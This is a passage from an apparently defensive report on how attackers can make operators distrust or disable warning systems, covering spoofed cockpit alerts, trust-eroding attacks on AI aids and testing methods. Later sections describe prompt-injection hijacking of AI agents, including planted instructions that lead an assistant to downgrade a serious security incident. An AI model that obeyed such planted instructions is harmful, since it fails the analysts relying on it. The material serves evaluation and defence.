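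Pilots obeyed an average of 4.5 false collision commands before they reduced the alerts. Most realised that the traffic wasn't real, partly because the controller couldn't see it and partly because the commands came so often. Some said they normally get one a year at most. Even then, they had no checklist for false collision alerts and had to keep obeying the commands until they reduced the alerts. Six also made their own avoiding manoeuvres, and two returned to the airport they had left. Three kept the system fully on and went on obeying because they thought reducing the alerts was riskier.

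The false glide path was harder to notice. Many pilots saw the problem only when the lights beside the runway, which also show whether an aircraft is too high, came into view. On average they aborted at 930 feet, just over a minute before touchdown. Nine of the 26 then chose a satellite-guided approach. An attacker who could also spoof satellite signals might therefore discredit one system to move crews onto another that is already compromised.

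The pilots knew that the study concerned cyberattacks, but not which systems the researchers would attack or when. Smith and colleagues think this made the pilots more alert, so their responses are a best case. They seem right about false commands, which an unsuspecting crew would probably follow for longer. But the same knowledge may have made the pilots more willing to disable a system than they would be on an ordinary flight. Carroll and colleagues found that pilots rarely think of an attack on ordinary flights.

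Other features of the experiment could have affected the results in either direction. The weather was good, the pilots had no colleague to consult, and 26 of the 30 felt the simulator limited them somewhat or heavily. The pilots all faced the attacks in the same order, so experience of one may have changed their response to the next. The sample was also small. If 12 of 30 pilots switch off the terrain system, the true rate could be from about 23% to 59%.

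The experiment shows that an attacker can get trained pilots to disable a safety system. It did not measure how pilots would respond to a genuine alert after the false ones, and it can't show how often disabling the system would lead to an accident.

### Terrain warnings since 2024

Satellite spoofing has since had a similar effect on real flights, mostly by accident. Most modern terrain warning systems have a basic part, which measures height above the ground with a radio altimeter, and a look-ahead part, which compares the aircraft's satellite position with a stored map. Spoofing corrupts the look-ahead part, and OPSGROUP called this its greatest safety concern. The resulting false alerts can continue after the satellite signal recovers, in many cases until landing, and some crews could not silence them.

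OPSGROUP advised crews to switch off look-ahead alerts in cruise if their airline's procedures allow it. It told them to obey basic alerts without delay, because satellite spoofing does not affect those. This advice is sensible for crews who fly past a conflict, but it may not work against an opponent who targets airliners. The false alert in the Oxford experiment was a basic one, based on simulated false radio-altimeter readings, so a capable attacker might imitate the alerts that crews still trust.

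A false terrain alert can also make it harder for two aircraft to resolve a conflict, because TCAS suppresses its own commands while a crew responds to the alert. Some crews who responded to false alerts at cruising altitude reported that their speed fell rapidly into the red, and OPSGROUP warned that such a response could stall the aircraft.

From January to July 2024, controllers at one air traffic control centre filed 2,021 reports of interference and classified 595 as spoofing, according to figures the centre gave OPSGROUP. They attributed 36 terrain alerts, 14 problems with collision avoidance and 8 climbs without coordination to spoofing. That is about six terrain alerts for every 100 spoofing reports. The true rate is probably higher, because a controller may never hear about a false alert that the crew ignores.

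More recent figures cover interference rather than false warnings. IATA recorded 57.1 losses of satellite signal per 1,000 flights in 2025, compared with 56.1 in 2024 and 28.1 in 2021. The 2025 figure is provisional and may rise as late reports arrive. IATA's assessment mentions a proposal to analyse terrain alerts linked to interference but doesn't say how many there were, and no industry-wide count seems to exist. It is therefore uncertain whether false terrain warnings are becoming more or less common.

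In a study of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers exposed to interference often took more than 30 minutes to recover. IATA lists both false and missing "pull up" calls among the possible effects, so a crew can't assume the system is working again just because the false alerts have stopped.

*GNSS Radio Frequency Interference and Signal Manipulation* (2026), by the pilots' federation IFALPA, warns of false runway alerts as well as false terrain alerts. It adds that interference can feed wrong positions to the collision avoidance system or cause the system's internal tests to disable it. The paper recommends a reset on the ground after every flight with suspected interference, but this does not help the crew during the flight.

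By July 2026, Europe's aviation safety agency was describing GNSS interference as part of "operational reality" for many crews. In *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing*, published on the agency's website, Franklin (2026) writes that crews may not know at first whether they have a technical fault, a problem limited to their own aircraft, or interference across the area. Franklin mainly recommends training, teamwork, alternative procedures and prompt reporting. These measures are reasonable, but pilots must still decide which of an unreliable system's warnings to believe.

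### Choosing errors that damage trust

An opponent who wants people to distrust an aid can choose which errors to cause. Lu, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust and Reliance*. Their 225 participants identified birds in photographs with the help of an AI. The AI was normally right 96% of the time, but the researchers attacked it on 5 of the first 16 photographs. They chose these 5 at random for some participants, and for others they chose photographs that people usually identify with confidence. Everyone then saw ten more photographs on which the AI was always right.

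People agreed with the AI less often on those ten photographs if the earlier attacks had hit the easy photographs (p = 0.031). Their stated trust was also lower, but not quite significantly (p = 0.07). It made no clear difference whether the AI's wrong answer was a random bird or the one least like the bird in the picture.

The effect was small, since the timing of the attacks explained only about 2% of the variation in agreement. The measure also counts photographs where people had chosen the AI's answer before seeing it. When Lu and colleagues looked only at cases where people first disagreed with the AI, they found no significant difference. Every participant faced attacks, so the experiment can't show how much the attacks reduced trust overall.

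Lu and colleagues then designed software that estimates a person's trust and chooses when to attack. It did better than simpler strategies, but they tested it on simulated people. The software would also need to see whether the person accepts each recommendation, which an opponent outside the control room usually couldn't do.

If the result with the birds carries over to warnings, the most damaging false alarms are those that operators can easily recognize as false, such as a "pull up" warning at 32,000 feet. This complicates the earlier suggestion that a false warning does little harm when the operator can disprove it quickly. The crew may lose only a few seconds, but they could find the next warning less convincing.

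### Persuasive reasons for wrong answers

An attacker may also want people to keep trusting an aid that is wrong. *When AI Persuades* reports an experiment in which 205 people each saw 40 questions with an AI's answers and explanations. Thirty of the answers were wrong, with explanations written to make them convincing. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they had based it on.

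Participants said they had relied mainly on the explanation in about 65% of cases. In those cases, trust averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, not a significant difference. This probably exaggerates the danger, because people who spotted an error were presumably more likely to say they had relied on their own knowledge, which would remove them from the comparison. Across all answers, trust averaged 4.38 for wrong ones and 4.75 for right ones, a modest but significant gap. The attack also used only the explanations that remained after the researchers discarded those an AI judge found least trustworthy.

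Difficulty mattered more than the overall averages suggest:

| Question | Average trust in wrong answers | Average trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy** | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| **Medium** | 4.79 | 4.88 |
| **Hard** | 4.72 | 4.52 |

On hard questions, people trusted the wrong answers slightly more. An operator who can't check a warning in time is in a similar position. An attacker who controlled a warning's text could therefore give a convincing reason for a false warning, or explain away a true one as a sensor fault.

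The paper also reports that trust falls when people repeatedly detect attacks. After ten detections in a row, average trust in the next answer was close to 2, compared with 4.1 after one detection. But the researchers counted an attack as detected whenever a participant rated a wrong answer 3 or lower. People who distrust everything would produce long runs of detections even if the attacks had no effect on them. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between people, trust declined by only about 0.2 points over the 40 questions. The experiment had no group without attacks, so boredom could also explain this decline.

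### Flooding the operator

An opponent can also trigger more warnings than people can examine. Tag and colleagues describe an airport where software checks passports and sends doubtful cases to an officer. If an attacker makes many ordinary travellers look doubtful, each referral can be justified, but the officers have less attention for everyone else. Tag and colleagues cite research in which performance declined on demanding tasks lasting 30 to 60 minutes. Their paper is conceptual, and they didn't test such an attack.

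In the earlier control-room example, the technician receives about 12 isolated detections an hour, nearly all of them false, and has time to check 30. If an opponent triggers another 36 an hour, the queue of unchecked detections grows by 18 every hour. If the technician takes them in order, a real attack on a single aircraft detected after one hour would wait 36 minutes for a check, and one detected after two hours would wait 72 minutes.

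Tag and colleagues suggest measuring operators' mental load with sensors. When it gets too high, the system could hold back interruptions or let the AI do more of the work. This may suit an office, but applying it to warnings of manipulation would be dangerous. An opponent could overload operators until the system held back a warning that mattered, or passed the decision to an AI with falsified inputs.

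They also suggest slipping in a few cases with known answers, to reveal when people have stopped examining what they approve. That seems safer, but it adds work for someone who already has too much. The technician would do better to start with the aircraft that have the least time left, because a detection near a runway can't wait 36 minutes. An opponent could still fake detections on those aircraft, but would have fewer aircraft to choose from.

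### Protecting the warning

No experiment seems to have tested any of the main defences by attacking the same warning with and without the defence. The Oxford results are the closest evidence for some of the defences, and engineering arguments support the others.

A warning that travels by a separate path is harder to corrupt along with the system it protects. IATA recommends that air traffic control providers maintain a ground-based terrain warning called Minimum Safe Altitude Warning. It compares an aircraft's reported pressure altitude with the lowest safe altitude and alerts the controller, who can warn the crew. Pressure altitude doesn't depend on satellites, but the system also needs the aircraft's position to choose the right minimum. It should take that position from radar rather than from the aircraft's own broadcasts.

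The link from the controller to the crew needs protection as well. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) found that weak authentication leaves the text messages between pilots and controllers open to forgery. Its example is a false message that cancels a clearance. An attacker could presumably send a false spoofing warning the same way. A separate path without authentication could give an attacker another target.

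The Oxford experiment with a false glide path gives some support for using independent sources. The runway lights didn't depend on the falsified signal, and they helped many pilots recognise the problem. But the help came late and depended on good visibility, so the experiment doesn't show that an independent warning would work in fog.

Giving a reason with each warning could help crews decide which warnings to disregard. To follow OPSGROUP's advice, pilots must know whether a terrain alert came from the radio altimeter or the satellite map, although either can trigger a "pull up" alert. A display could add "RADIO HEIGHT" or "GPS MAP" to the alert. *When AI Persuades* suggests why the reason should be a fixed label or a measurement rather than a fluent explanation. It proposes templates and marks for verified claims but does not test either. If an opponent has falsified the measurement behind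 a reason, the reason gives no protection unless the operator can compare that measurement with something else.

A partial shut-off keeps some protection when a warning becomes unbearable. In the Oxford experiment, 24 pilots set TCAS to advisories only. Fifteen left it there and could still hear about nearby traffic. The other nine switched it off after about three more false advisories. Two other pilots went straight from full alerts to standby. In the terrain attack, for which the paper describes no middle setting, 12 of the 20 pilots who made a second approach switched the system off entirely. A middle setting may therefore prevent some complete shut-offs, but the two attacks differed too much for a fair comparison.

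OPSGROUP's advice to switch off only the look-ahead alerts is a partial shut-off too. This is reasonable in cruise, far above any mountain. Lower down, the crew would lose their earliest warning of rising ground, so they should turn the alerts back on once the reason for switching them off has passed.

Restoring warnings automatically would prevent crews from forgetting to switch them back on. OPSGROUP currently tells crews to set reminders tied to a place on the route rather than a time, since spoofing can falsify the aircraft's clock. It also suggests waiting for a period of normal satellite readings, for example ten minutes, before starting to recover systems. A system that restored warnings after ten normal minutes would sometimes do so too early, given IATA's recovery times and the risk that a receiver looks normal while still holding false data. A better system would wait until the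 satellite position had agreed with an independent source, then restore the warning and tell the crew. The crew should be able to postpone this, because an alarm that keeps returning during an attack would give them another reason to distrust it.

The rate of warnings can reveal an attack, especially when the warning is normally rare. Suppose a pilot averages one collision command in a year of 500 flights, and the commands occur at random. Two on the same flight would happen by chance about once in 1,000 years of flying. Real commands are probably not independent, since busy airspace can produce several, but a third command within half an hour should still make a crew suspicious. Software could detect this pattern before the point at which most of the Oxford pilots reduced their alerts.

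The same method works poorly for common warnings. In the control room, where about 12 false detections an hour are normal, an attacker who added five in an hour would probably go unnoticed, because chance alone produces 17 or more in about one hour in ten. An hour with 48 would be an obvious anomaly, but a patient attacker could discredit the warning slowly, much as a spoofer can shift a position slowly enough to stay under an alarm limit.

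Designers also need to know the normal rate of warnings for each place and type of aircraft. Boeing's monitoring software also logs where each aircraft was when the symptoms occurred (Thomas, Murphy and colleagues, 2026, *Boeing's Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI*), so it could help supply these rates. Comparing these rates with current warnings across a region would require live monitoring, but GAO found in September 2026 that the FAA had no defined way to detect all such radio threats in real time.

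An unusual rate should never silence the warning automatically, because an opponent could then switch it off by triggering it often enough. The system should leave the warning on and add what it has found, such as "THIRD COLLISION COMMAND IN 20 MINUTES. ASK CONTROLLER FOR TRAFFIC." The crew would still have to obey each command while waiting for the answer, since one of the aircraft might be real.

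## Testing the warning and training its users

Suppliers can measure a detector's accuracy on recorded data without involving operators, so they are most likely to offer accuracy as evidence. A buyer or regulator should ask for evidence that operators make better decisions with the warning than without it.

### Why detector accuracy isn't enough

The detector in the earlier examples has a 95% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, so when one window in 1,000 contains an attack, about 9% of its warnings are true. A second detector might have an 85% hit rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate, in which case about 46% of its warnings would be true. If operators act on half of the true warnings from the first detector and 90% of those from the second, they respond to 48% of attacks with the first and 77% with the second. These response rates are hypothetical, and the real ones can't be measured by testing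 the detectors without operators.

Published accuracy can also mislead about the detector itself. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined 11 evaluations of detectors for AI agents that an attacker has redirected, for example with instructions hidden in an email. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples in test sets that also included normal activity. No evaluation varied that share, and only one included attackers who adapted to the detector.

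In one set of tests, a detector gave an attack a higher score than a harmless session about 88% of the time. If 2% of sessions were attacks, it would still give about 12 false alerts for every true one. The share of alerts that were true ranged from 4% to 12%, depending on how many of the harmless sessions resembled attacks. A supplier could therefore raise this figure considerably by testing on harmless sessions that look little like attacks.

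Abbasi and colleagues also found that a detector that does well on one collection of recordings may not do well on another. One type of detector was nearly perfect when they trained and tested it on the same collection, but no better than chance on that collection when they trained it on a different one. Five stock phrases appeared in 99.6% of that collection's successful attacks and in none of its harmless sessions, so a detector could do well by recognising them. A buyer should test on its own data, with attacks the supplier has not seen.

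### Proposals for testing the whole decision

*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) proposes starting a test from the outcome that the system must protect. In its example, an AI assistant ranks security alerts, and an attacker plants instructions in material that the assistant later reads. The assistant then downgrades a serious incident, so the system fails at its job even though nobody has broken into the server.

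The testers first write down a requirement specific enough to test, such as "Nobody closes a serious incident without an analyst's confirmation." They work out which of the AI's outputs affect whether the requirement is met, how an attacker could influence those outputs, and what would count as a failure. They then run attack scenarios, repeatedly if the system's behaviour varies, and report how often each one succeeded. If people take part in the decision, the report should also record how the AI's output affected what they thought or did.

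For a spoofing warning, the requirement might be that no crew continues a satellite-guided approach in cloud based on a false position. Such a requirement is much closer to what a regulator needs than a detector's hit rate is. But Allahbakhsh and colleagues define a failure as something an adversary causes, so an ordinary false alarm would not count, and a warning could pass their test and still leave operators worse off. They illustrate the method with an example rather than a trial, so it remains a proposal.

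### A comparison that a regulator could demand

To account for false alarms, the test should compare two randomly assigned groups of the people who will use the system. Both groups get the same briefing about manipulation, the same fallback and the same recorded inputs, but only one group gets the warning. If only that group were briefed, a benefit could come from the briefing rather than the warning.

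| | What the group with the warning gets | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack, detector gives an alarm** | True warning | How many errors the warning prevents |
| **Attack, detector gives no alarm** | Silence | Whether people check less because they have a warning system |
| **No attack, detector gives an alarm** | False warning | How many errors the warning causes |
| **No attack, detector gives no alarm** | Silence | Whether having the system helps or hinders ordinary work |

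Testing with attacks that the detector misses is particularly important. The pilots tested by Gontar and colleagues had no warning system to rely on, so their flights without a warning couldn't show whether having such a system makes people less careful.

Operators should do their whole job during the test, at the workload of a busy shift. The people playing the attacker should know the detector, its thresholds and the rules for merging or suppressing warnings, and have time to practise against them. They should try to falsify an input without setting off an alarm. They should also try triggering false warnings before a real attack, since the Oxford simulator study found that false warnings can lead people to switch off a safety system.

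Five measures cover most of what can go wrong:

| Measure | What to record |
|---|---|
| **Decision quality** | Harmful decisions, counted separately for periods with and without an attack |
| **Time to decide** | The share of operators who decide correctly within the decision window, timed from the start of the attack |
| **Attention left for the main task** | Errors in the main task and, if possible, where operators look |
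| **Response to the next true warning** | How well operators handle a real attack after a realistic number of false warnings |
| **Switching off** | How often operators mute, reduce or disable the warning, and for how long |

Tests should report the share of operators who decide in time rather than the average response time, because the average leaves out operators who never respond. Timing should start when the attack begins rather than when the alarm sounds, or a slow detector will look better than it is. If operators can disable the warning at work, they must also be able to disable it in the simulator.

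### Sixty trials without a failure

Suppose 60 operators each face one attack with the warning, and all respond correctly. The true failure rate could still be about 5%, because at that rate nearly one in 20 such tests would have no failures. One failure among the 60 would raise the upper limit, at 95% confidence, to about 7.7%. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 trials without a failure, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000.

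These figures assume that the trials are independent. Sixty attacks on three operators would mostly show how those three behave.

Showing that a warning helps can take fewer people than showing that failures are rare. If the warning reduced wrong decisions from 60% to 30%, as the cockpit averages suggest, 42 operators in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A buyer can therefore expect evidence of a large benefit well before evidence that failures are rare.

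Rare attacks make a realistic test very long. The following figures are for one group with five-minute windows and the detector from the earlier examples:

| Windows with an attack | Hours needed for 60 attacks | False warnings in that time | Share of warnings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 in 1,000** | 5,000 | About 600 | 9% |
| **1 in 100** | 500 | About 59 | 49% |
| **1 in 20** | 100 | About 11 | 83% |
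| **1 in 5** | 25 | 2 or 3 | 96% |

Raising the attack rate to one window in five cuts the test from 5,000 hours to 25. But operators would then see only two or three false warnings among nearly 60 true ones. They would have little reason to distrust the system, so the test would be almost no use for studying alert fatigue.

A better compromise is to give each operator one attack at an unpredictable time. With 60 operators in each group and eight-hour shifts, the test takes 960 hours rather than 10,000. Until the attack begins, the shift can be as uneventful as a real one. The testers can also compare operators who face the attack early with those who face it after several false warnings.

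A test lasting one shift is too short to reveal alarm fatigue that builds up over weeks. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a crew watching one aircraft's position would get only about one false warning in eight hours. A regulator could instead approve the warning for a limited period and require records of how users respond to it and when they switch it off. Those records would show whether users stop responding, but seldom how many attacks the detector missed.

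### How a high attack rate distorts vigilance

People are more likely to miss something when they expect it to be rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports an experiment in which people searching images missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, explain that this happens mainly because people want more evidence before reporting a target, rather than because they become worse at telling targets from non-targets.

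A second opinion doesn't always help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images. When 10% of the images showed such cells, students missed 51% of them. Taking the majority view of seven students raised the miss rate further, because most students made the same error.

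This casts doubt on how accurately operators check for an attack after a warning. In Duke University's drone experiment, 53% of the warnings were true, so participants had good reason to expect an attack when they checked. If only 9% of warnings are true, an operator is in much the same position as the students for whom 10% of the cells were cancerous, and would probably miss real attacks more often than the Duke participants did.

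The size of this effect on operators is hard to predict. Caruso and colleagues cite recent experiments, including one on road hazards, in which rare targets made people more reluctant to report them, but only if people learned after each trial whether they had been right. Operators often don't learn whether a suspected attack was real, so a test should give them only the feedback they would get at work. Feedback after every decision could create a bias they wouldn't have on the job.

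An organisation can also make attacks seem less rare by adding known examples. Airport security does this by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* by Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of the ordinary trials. The students found more of the Ts in these trials when the researchers added 50 others with feedback. This worked both when all 50 contained a T and were scattered through the task, and when half contained one and were grouped together. False alarms stayed at about 2% or less.

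In another experiment with two targets, T and O, the benefit for each depended on how often it appeared in the added trials. Eye tracking showed that people looked more towards items resembling the target they had seen most often. Practice attacks could therefore help operators spot one kind of manipulation but do little to help them spot another, which an opponent could exploit by changing methods.

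Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that in an earlier experiment, bursts of frequent targets also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test cases to breast screening did not improve detection over having two people read each scan.

In a field experiment with 290 participants on a medical labelling site, Epping and colleagues kept the true share of cancerous cells at 20%. Among the images that came with feedback, the share was 20% for some participants and 50% for the others. Participants who saw more cancerous cells in the feedback missed fewer, but raised more false alarms. If practice attacks have the same effect on operators, the operators will catch more real attacks but also report more false ones, which is useful only if a false report does little harm.

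### Training to discriminate or only to suspect

Training should help operators catch more attacks without making them mistake ordinary faults for attacks more often. If both increase, operators have become more suspicious but may be no better at telling attacks from faults. To measure this, a study needs to include periods without an attack, and preferably some ordinary faults. The available training studies mostly lack this evidence.

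Hagl, Boonsong and colleagues (2026), in *Fake Aircraft, Real Threats*, trained eight experienced Swedish air traffic controllers to recognise attacks on aircraft position broadcasts. The attacks included duplicate aircraft, false altitudes and aircraft that appeared to stop in mid-air. Each controller had a practice run, a briefing, a 25-minute scored run, a training video and another scored run. In the simulator, aircraft already on the screen had a 30% chance of being attacked, and later arrivals had a 40% chance.

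Seven of the eight controllers improved, and the average score rose from −391 to −199. The change was statistically significant, but there was no control group, so practice alone could explain it. The researchers also didn't score the controllers' main task, so watching for attacks may have distracted them from the traffic.

The scores suggest a more serious problem, which is that the controllers made many wrong reports. A correct report earned up to 100 points, a missed attack or wrong report lost up to 100, and the researchers divided the total by the number of attacks. If the scoring worked as the paper describes, a controller who reported nothing could not have scored below −100, and would have beaten the average in both runs. To average −391 in the earlier run, the controllers must have made at least about three wrong reports for every attack. In the later run, they must have made at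 least about one.

Some of these reports may have named the wrong kind of attack rather than flagged an unaffected aircraft. But reporting less would have raised the score, so the improvement doesn't show that controllers got better at recognising attacks. Separate counts of missed attacks and wrong reports would help show whether they did. One controller also said that it is hard to stay vigilant at work for something that almost never happens. The simulation had too many attacks to test this.

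Israeli and French aviation authorities, Israel's cyber directorate and the airline ASL ran a more realistic trial, reported in *Détermination du Besoin de Formation à la Cybersécurité pour les Pilotes* (Eymoz, Geslain and colleagues, 2023). Eight two-pilot crews flew a simulated cargo flight from Lyon to Bergamo, which they thought was an ordinary training session. Just before it, some crews studied a computer file on cyber threats, while the others received only material on an unrelated rudder programme.

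Each crew faced five attacks. The controller saw a false altitude, a forged message gave the wrong aircraft weight, and the fuel gauges showed fuel increasing in flight. The GPS position then drifted by about 100 metres a minute during the approach, and finally a false terrain alert sounded with the runway in sight.

All the crews flew safely, and reading the study file made no clear difference. One crew that had read it mentioned cybersecurity once, but no crew realised that it was facing a series of attacks, and nobody suggested this in the debriefings. The crews handled the GPS drift and the false terrain alert correctly because they had alarms and procedures for them. They did much worse with the impossible increase in fuel, for which they had neither. This suggests that giving crews a clear sign and a procedure helps more than teaching them to identify the attacker.

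Twelve of the 16 pilots answered a later survey. Two-thirds said they were more aware of how cyberattacks affect flight safety, and more than 90% said they were more aware of the need to report possible attacks. Eymoz and colleagues conclude that the simulator session raised awareness, which seems right. But they didn't test the pilots again, so the pilots may have become more suspicious without getting better at recognising an attack. They also warn that training could lead crews to blame cyberattacks for ambiguous problems with other causes.

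The West Point experiment offers a little more evidence that people can tell right advice from wrong. Cadets resisted wrong advice better than civilians did, apparently without rejecting more right advice. If they had merely become suspicious, they should have rejected more of both. But the figures for right advice are unreliable.

Kahn and colleagues partly credit West Point's teaching on decisions and AI, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* overstates what the experiment showed, since the researchers didn't randomly assign people to attend West Point. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told the outlet that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

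Another result in the paper gives some reason to doubt that AI teaching explains the difference between cadets and other participants. When the statistical model controlled for whether someone was a cadet, people with more knowledge and experience of AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice. This is weak evidence, because the quiz measuring AI knowledge had only two questions. General military training, selection for West Point or greater care with the task could also have produced the difference.

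The cadets' greater trust in an adviser described as well tested isn't evidence that they could tell good advice from bad, either. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right separately from that description, so the description didn't indicate which advice was wrong.

A better training study would randomly assign operators to training, then test both groups on attacks, ordinary faults and uneventful periods. It would also measure how well they performed their main task, and repeat the test some months later.

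### Grounds for rejecting a warning

A buyer or regulator should reject a warning if any of these is true:

- The supplier offers only detector accuracy, or measured it at an attack rate far above the one the buyer expects.
- Nobody who knows the detector has tried to evade it and to trigger false warnings.
- The test had no comparison group with the same briefing and fallback but no warning.
- At the expected attack rate, the harm from false warnings and from reduced checking outweighs the harm that true warnings prevent.
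- Too few operators can complete the check and act within the decision window.
- The recommended check or fallback depends on the input that the warning calls suspect.
- Operators handle the main task worse with the warning, and the benefit during attacks doesn't justify the loss.
- After a realistic number of false warnings, operators handle a real attack no better than people without the warning.
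- Operators often mute or disable the warning, and the supplier has no safe way to restore it.
- The test included too few independent attacks to rule out a failure rate that the buyer can't accept.
- The warning works only after training that makes operators blame attacks for ordinary faults.
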